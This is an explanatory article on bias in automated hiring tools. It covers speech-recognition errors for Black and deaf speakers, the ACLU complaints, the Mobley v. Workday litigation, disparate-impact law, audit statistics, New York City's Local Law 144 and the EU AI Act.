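A test of five speech recognisers found that they mistranscribed 35% of Black speakers' words and 19% of white speakers' (Stanford University, 2020). They got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain it. Recognisers have improved since, but Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems still make far more errors for Black speakers.

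Suppose a model awards one point for each of ten technical terms, a white applicant and a Black applicant each use all ten, and the recogniser makes errors independently at the 2020 rates. The white applicant gets 8.1 points on average and the Black applicant 6.5. If each term is three words long and the recogniser must get all three right, the averages fall to 5.3 (10 × 0.81³) and 2.7 (10 × 0.65³).

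This model does not need to infer anyone's race, and its labels can be fair, so the mechanism differs from leakage. FairCVtest could not reveal it because every synthetic applicant had accurate form data. The two mechanisms can also combine, since a garbled transcript is a proxy for an accent or a disability, and a model trained on biased ratings could learn to penalise garbled transcripts.

It is less certain whether transcription errors change real scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, studied two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They had each interview transcribed by a human and by four automatic methods, then trained scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial recognisers were biased in nearly all comparisons by race, gender and whether English was the speaker's first language.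 But this caused no meaningful bias in the scores, either in average differences between groups or in how well the scores matched human ratings.

This may be because a long answer contains many clues to its quality, so a model can lose some of the words and still rank it correctly. The ten-term example does not have these extra clues. However, Hickman and colleagues did not compare deaf and hearing speakers, and the errors can be far more frequent for deaf speakers.

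### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised this problem in a March 2025 complaint to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The ACLU filed it for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit over five tax seasons, the last three as a team lead. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites research in which speech recognisers got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

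According to the complaint, D.K. applied for promotion in 2024 and had to take a HireVue video interview. She asked for captions written by a person. Intuit told her that the software had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and relied on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

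Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. No outcome of the complaint had become public by early December 2026.

If HireVue is right, speech recognition cannot have lowered D.K.'s interview score, but her claim about the captions would be unaffected. The complaint includes no score or transcript from the interview. Its claim that software assessed her is an inference from what the system can do. The feedback's return address and generic wording led D.K. to believe it was automated.

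The complaint describes a more direct example from her earlier work at Intuit. Software there scored how closely she followed a script on customer calls. It misinterpreted her deaf accent as departures from the script and lowered her score. By her account, supervisors said they could not correct the measurement and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

The ACLU raised similar concerns about another vendor in October 2026, when it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence that resembles diagnostic tests for autism. It also covers the company's AI video interviews, which ACLU (2026) argues may work less well for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

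## Mobley v. Workday and the laws that require bias audits

The ACLU took its complaints to government agencies, whereas rejected applicants sued a software vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known US court case about automated screening. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the suit in a federal court in California in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down.

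Mobley's allegations appear in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job that closely matched the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them.

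The plaintiffs allege both conditions under which leakage causes harm. They say a tool can detect race from a zip code, a college or membership of certain groups. They also say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could teach it those employers' past preferences. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

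The company also says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). A tool that fits this description could still discriminate, because a degree from Morehouse is both a qualification and a cue to race and gender.

### Disparate impact and business necessity

The surviving claims all allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. In 1991, Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination.

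A plaintiff must identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice causes it. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative that would serve its needs. The defence is easier under the federal age discrimination law, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

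Plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that a model inferred anyone's race, but evidence about proxies can help them at each stage. If a tool marks applicants down for career gaps, and women have more of them, the gaps help explain the disparity. The employer must then show that people with gaps do the job worse, and a version of the tool that ignores gaps is an obvious alternative. Employers often defend a test by showing that its scores predict supervisors' ratings, but biased ratings would favour a biased model, as the biased labels did in FairCVtest.

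In these cases, a selection-rate ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 can support a claim but does not prove it, and a higher ratio does not defeat it. Under the federal guidelines that contain the rule, smaller differences in selection rates can also count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant.

A balanced final result is not a complete defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees seeking promotion failed a written test more often than white employees, but the state then promoted a higher share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate did not excuse the test.

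Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

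### The rulings from 2024 to 2026

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. He had not specified whether the tools applied employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both (Law and the Workplace, 2024).

In July 2024 Judge Lin let the amended case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. Federal law covers "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's software. Lin gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that secretly makes its tool screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who didn't know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agent liability it seems nobody would be. She wrote that the maker of a spreadsheet or an email program is different because its product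 takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

Workday argued that Mobley had not disclosed his race or age when he applied. In the same order, Lin found it plausible that the tools could perceive both from his college, graduation year and work history. Lin still dismissed his intentional discrimination claim because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. Courts grant preliminary certification almost routinely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and can reverse it after seeing more evidence. In July 2025 she refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024, from the collective (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims*, 2025).

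Three more named plaintiffs later joined, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026, Lin decided which claims could go forward, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood detail in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She allowed the California claims, even for people who live and apply elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. She also allowed Jill Hughes's claim that the tools detect illness through proxies such as medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Hughes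 alleges discrimination based on her asthma and history of cancer.

| Claim or theory | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants, federal law | Continues |
| Disparate impact on women, federal law | Continues |
| Disparate impact on applicants aged 40 or over, federal law | Continues as a preliminary collective action |
| Disparate impact on disabled applicants, federal law | Continues, including Hughes's claim |
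| Race, sex and age discrimination, California law | Continues |
| One plaintiff's race claim as an Asian American | Dismissed in June 2026 because the court had not authorised it |
| Intentional discrimination by race or age | Dismissed in July 2024, but may return if evidence of intent emerges |
| Workday's liability as an employment agency | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Workday's liability for using the tools in its own hiring | Struck out in June 2026 because the court had not authorised it |

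### What the plaintiffs have proved so far

The plaintiffs have not yet proved any of these claims. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, on a motion to dismiss, the court asks whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true. No court has found that Workday's tools have a disparate impact, or even that they scored Mobley.

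The rejections are weak evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Many applicants have a much lower chance. Even without discrimination, someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time would have about a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections (0.98¹⁰⁰). A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but a simple automated rule, such as one requiring a licence, could also produce it.

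The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed the motion and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that for most of them there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

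Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that people can fail repeatedly without the AI features. But when most applications fail anyway, a list of failures would look much the same whether or not the features made failure somewhat more likely for one group.

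### The evidence an outsider would need

Selection rates for each group, with and without the disputed features, would be more informative. An expert could compare the rates at one employer before and after it switched a feature on, and check whether the gap between groups changed more than at employers that never used the feature. This would require records of who applied, what the tool recommended and what happened next.

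Such records are hard to get. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Meanwhile, some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler also let Workday withhold its own bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

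She did order Workday to produce government reports about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. One of these reports, the EEO-1, counts employees by race, sex and type of job. It can show that a workforce is unbalanced, but not which applicants a tool screened out.

The dispute over evidence has also slowed the case. In January 2026, two days before the plaintiffs' request for class certification was due, the US District Court for the Northern District of California questioned whether their lawyers could adequately represent the class. The lawyers had asked for six more months, saying that Workday's evidence was late or incomplete and that they had postponed nearly all their depositions.

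Even complete records would not separate differences in qualifications from the effects of proxies, which *PopResume*'s causal analysis tries to do. An expert with access to the tool could run a counterfactual test, replacing Morehouse with a college of similar standing on many résumés like Mobley's and comparing the scores. The test would not require anyone's demographic data, but finding out how many people the tool affected would require the records.

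### Inferring missing demographic data

Workday says the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, so their expert did not analyse it.

A graduation year gives a rough age. For example, someone who finished college in 1995 at 22 turned 40 in 2013. But the estimate will be too low for people who graduated later in life, and older applicants may leave the year out to avoid discrimination. The missing ages would then mostly belong to older applicants, the group under study.

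For race, US researchers often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial mix of people who have the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose a surname belongs to equal numbers of Black and white people, and the share of the country's Black population living in the applicant's neighbourhood is four times the share of its white population living there. The odds that the applicant is Black rather than white rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. It works poorly for surnames and neighbourhoods that Black and white people share, and auditors cannot use it without applicants' names.

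Errors in the inferred groups can hide a real disparity. Suppose half the applicants are Black and half are white, and a tool advances 20% of the Black applicants and 30% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor infers race correctly for 75% of each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions. A quarter of the applicants labelled Black are then white, so the rate for those labelled Black is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 30% = 22.5%. The rate for those labelled white is 27.5%. The ratio rises to 0.82 and passes the benchmark.

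The audit instead overstates the disparity if the tool and the auditor rely on the same proxy. Suppose 75% of the Black applicants and 25% of the white applicants live in one district, and the tool advances 20% of the people from that district and 30% of everyone else. The true rates are 22.5% for Black applicants and 27.5% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.82. An auditor who infers race from the district will compare 20% with 30% and report a ratio of 0.67.

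The inference is right 75% of the time in both cases, so the auditor cannot correct the ratio from its accuracy alone. The auditor also needs to know whether the mistakes are related to the tool's decisions. A sample of applicants who have stated their own race would help show this.

### What New York City's audits compute

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. These summaries give outsiders some of the figures they lack elsewhere.

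For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's guidance does not allow the auditor to infer missing demographic data, so the auditor reports how many people could not be classified.

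The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one does not by itself bar an employer from using the tool. It also does not require figures for age or disability, so an employer could comply fully without measuring two of the disparities alleged in *Mobley*.

Using the median can also make a disparity look smaller. In the worked example with absolute error, the ratio was 0.79 for the top half of applicants and 0.25 for the top tenth. An audit under the city's rules would report 0.79 even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth.

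Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the candidate notices that the law requires. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio could avoid publishing it by deciding that the law does not apply.

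Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, as Mills notes, but enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had found one case of non-compliance in its review of 32 companies. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### How an overall ratio can hide a proxy

An audit can combine results from different jobs, and in some cases from different employers. A model can then pass even if it disadvantages the same group in every job.

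Suppose a model lowers the scores of applicants with career gaps. Half of the women and a tenth of the men have gaps, and applicants with gaps are just as qualified as those without. An employer uses the model for two jobs. For the support job, it advances 60% of applicants without a gap and 20% of those with one. For the engineering job, it advances 20% of applicants without a gap and none of those with one.

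| Job | Women advanced | Men advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 280 of 700 (40%) | 168 of 300 (56%) | 0.71 |
| Engineering | 30 of 300 (10%) | 126 of 700 (18%) | 0.56 |
| Both jobs together | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 294 of 1,000 (29.4%) | 1.05 |

The combined audit would report a ratio of 0.95, with men as the less selected group. Women do worse in both jobs, but most of them applied for the one where the model advances more people. Sellers mentions Stanford research that similarly found that a tool can pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out Black applicants.

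Separate audits for each job would show the disparity but not its cause. To find the cause, auditors would have to add a career gap to a résumé and check whether the score changes, a counterfactual test that Local Law 144 does not require.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties before and during a system's use rather than relying on one published ratio. It classes AI systems used to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers, usually the vendors, must check training and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also document the system and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Most vendors of recruitment software can assess their own compliance.

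Employers that use such a system must tell candidates they are using it, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or threshold, so two vendors could examine similar systems differently and reach different conclusions.

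EU privacy law generally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to check whether a system disadvantages a group. Article 10(5) of the Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such information only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the information, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Gender and age are not in this restricted category, so providers do not need the exception to test for gender or age bias.

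Even with the allowance, a vendor whose customers never ask applicants about ethnicity has to find volunteers who will state it, or infer it with the errors described above.

Under the 2024 text, the duties for recruitment systems would begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and extending the allowance for sensitive data to organisations that use AI systems. Employers therefore need to check both the original Act and the amending legislation to know which duties apply to them and when.
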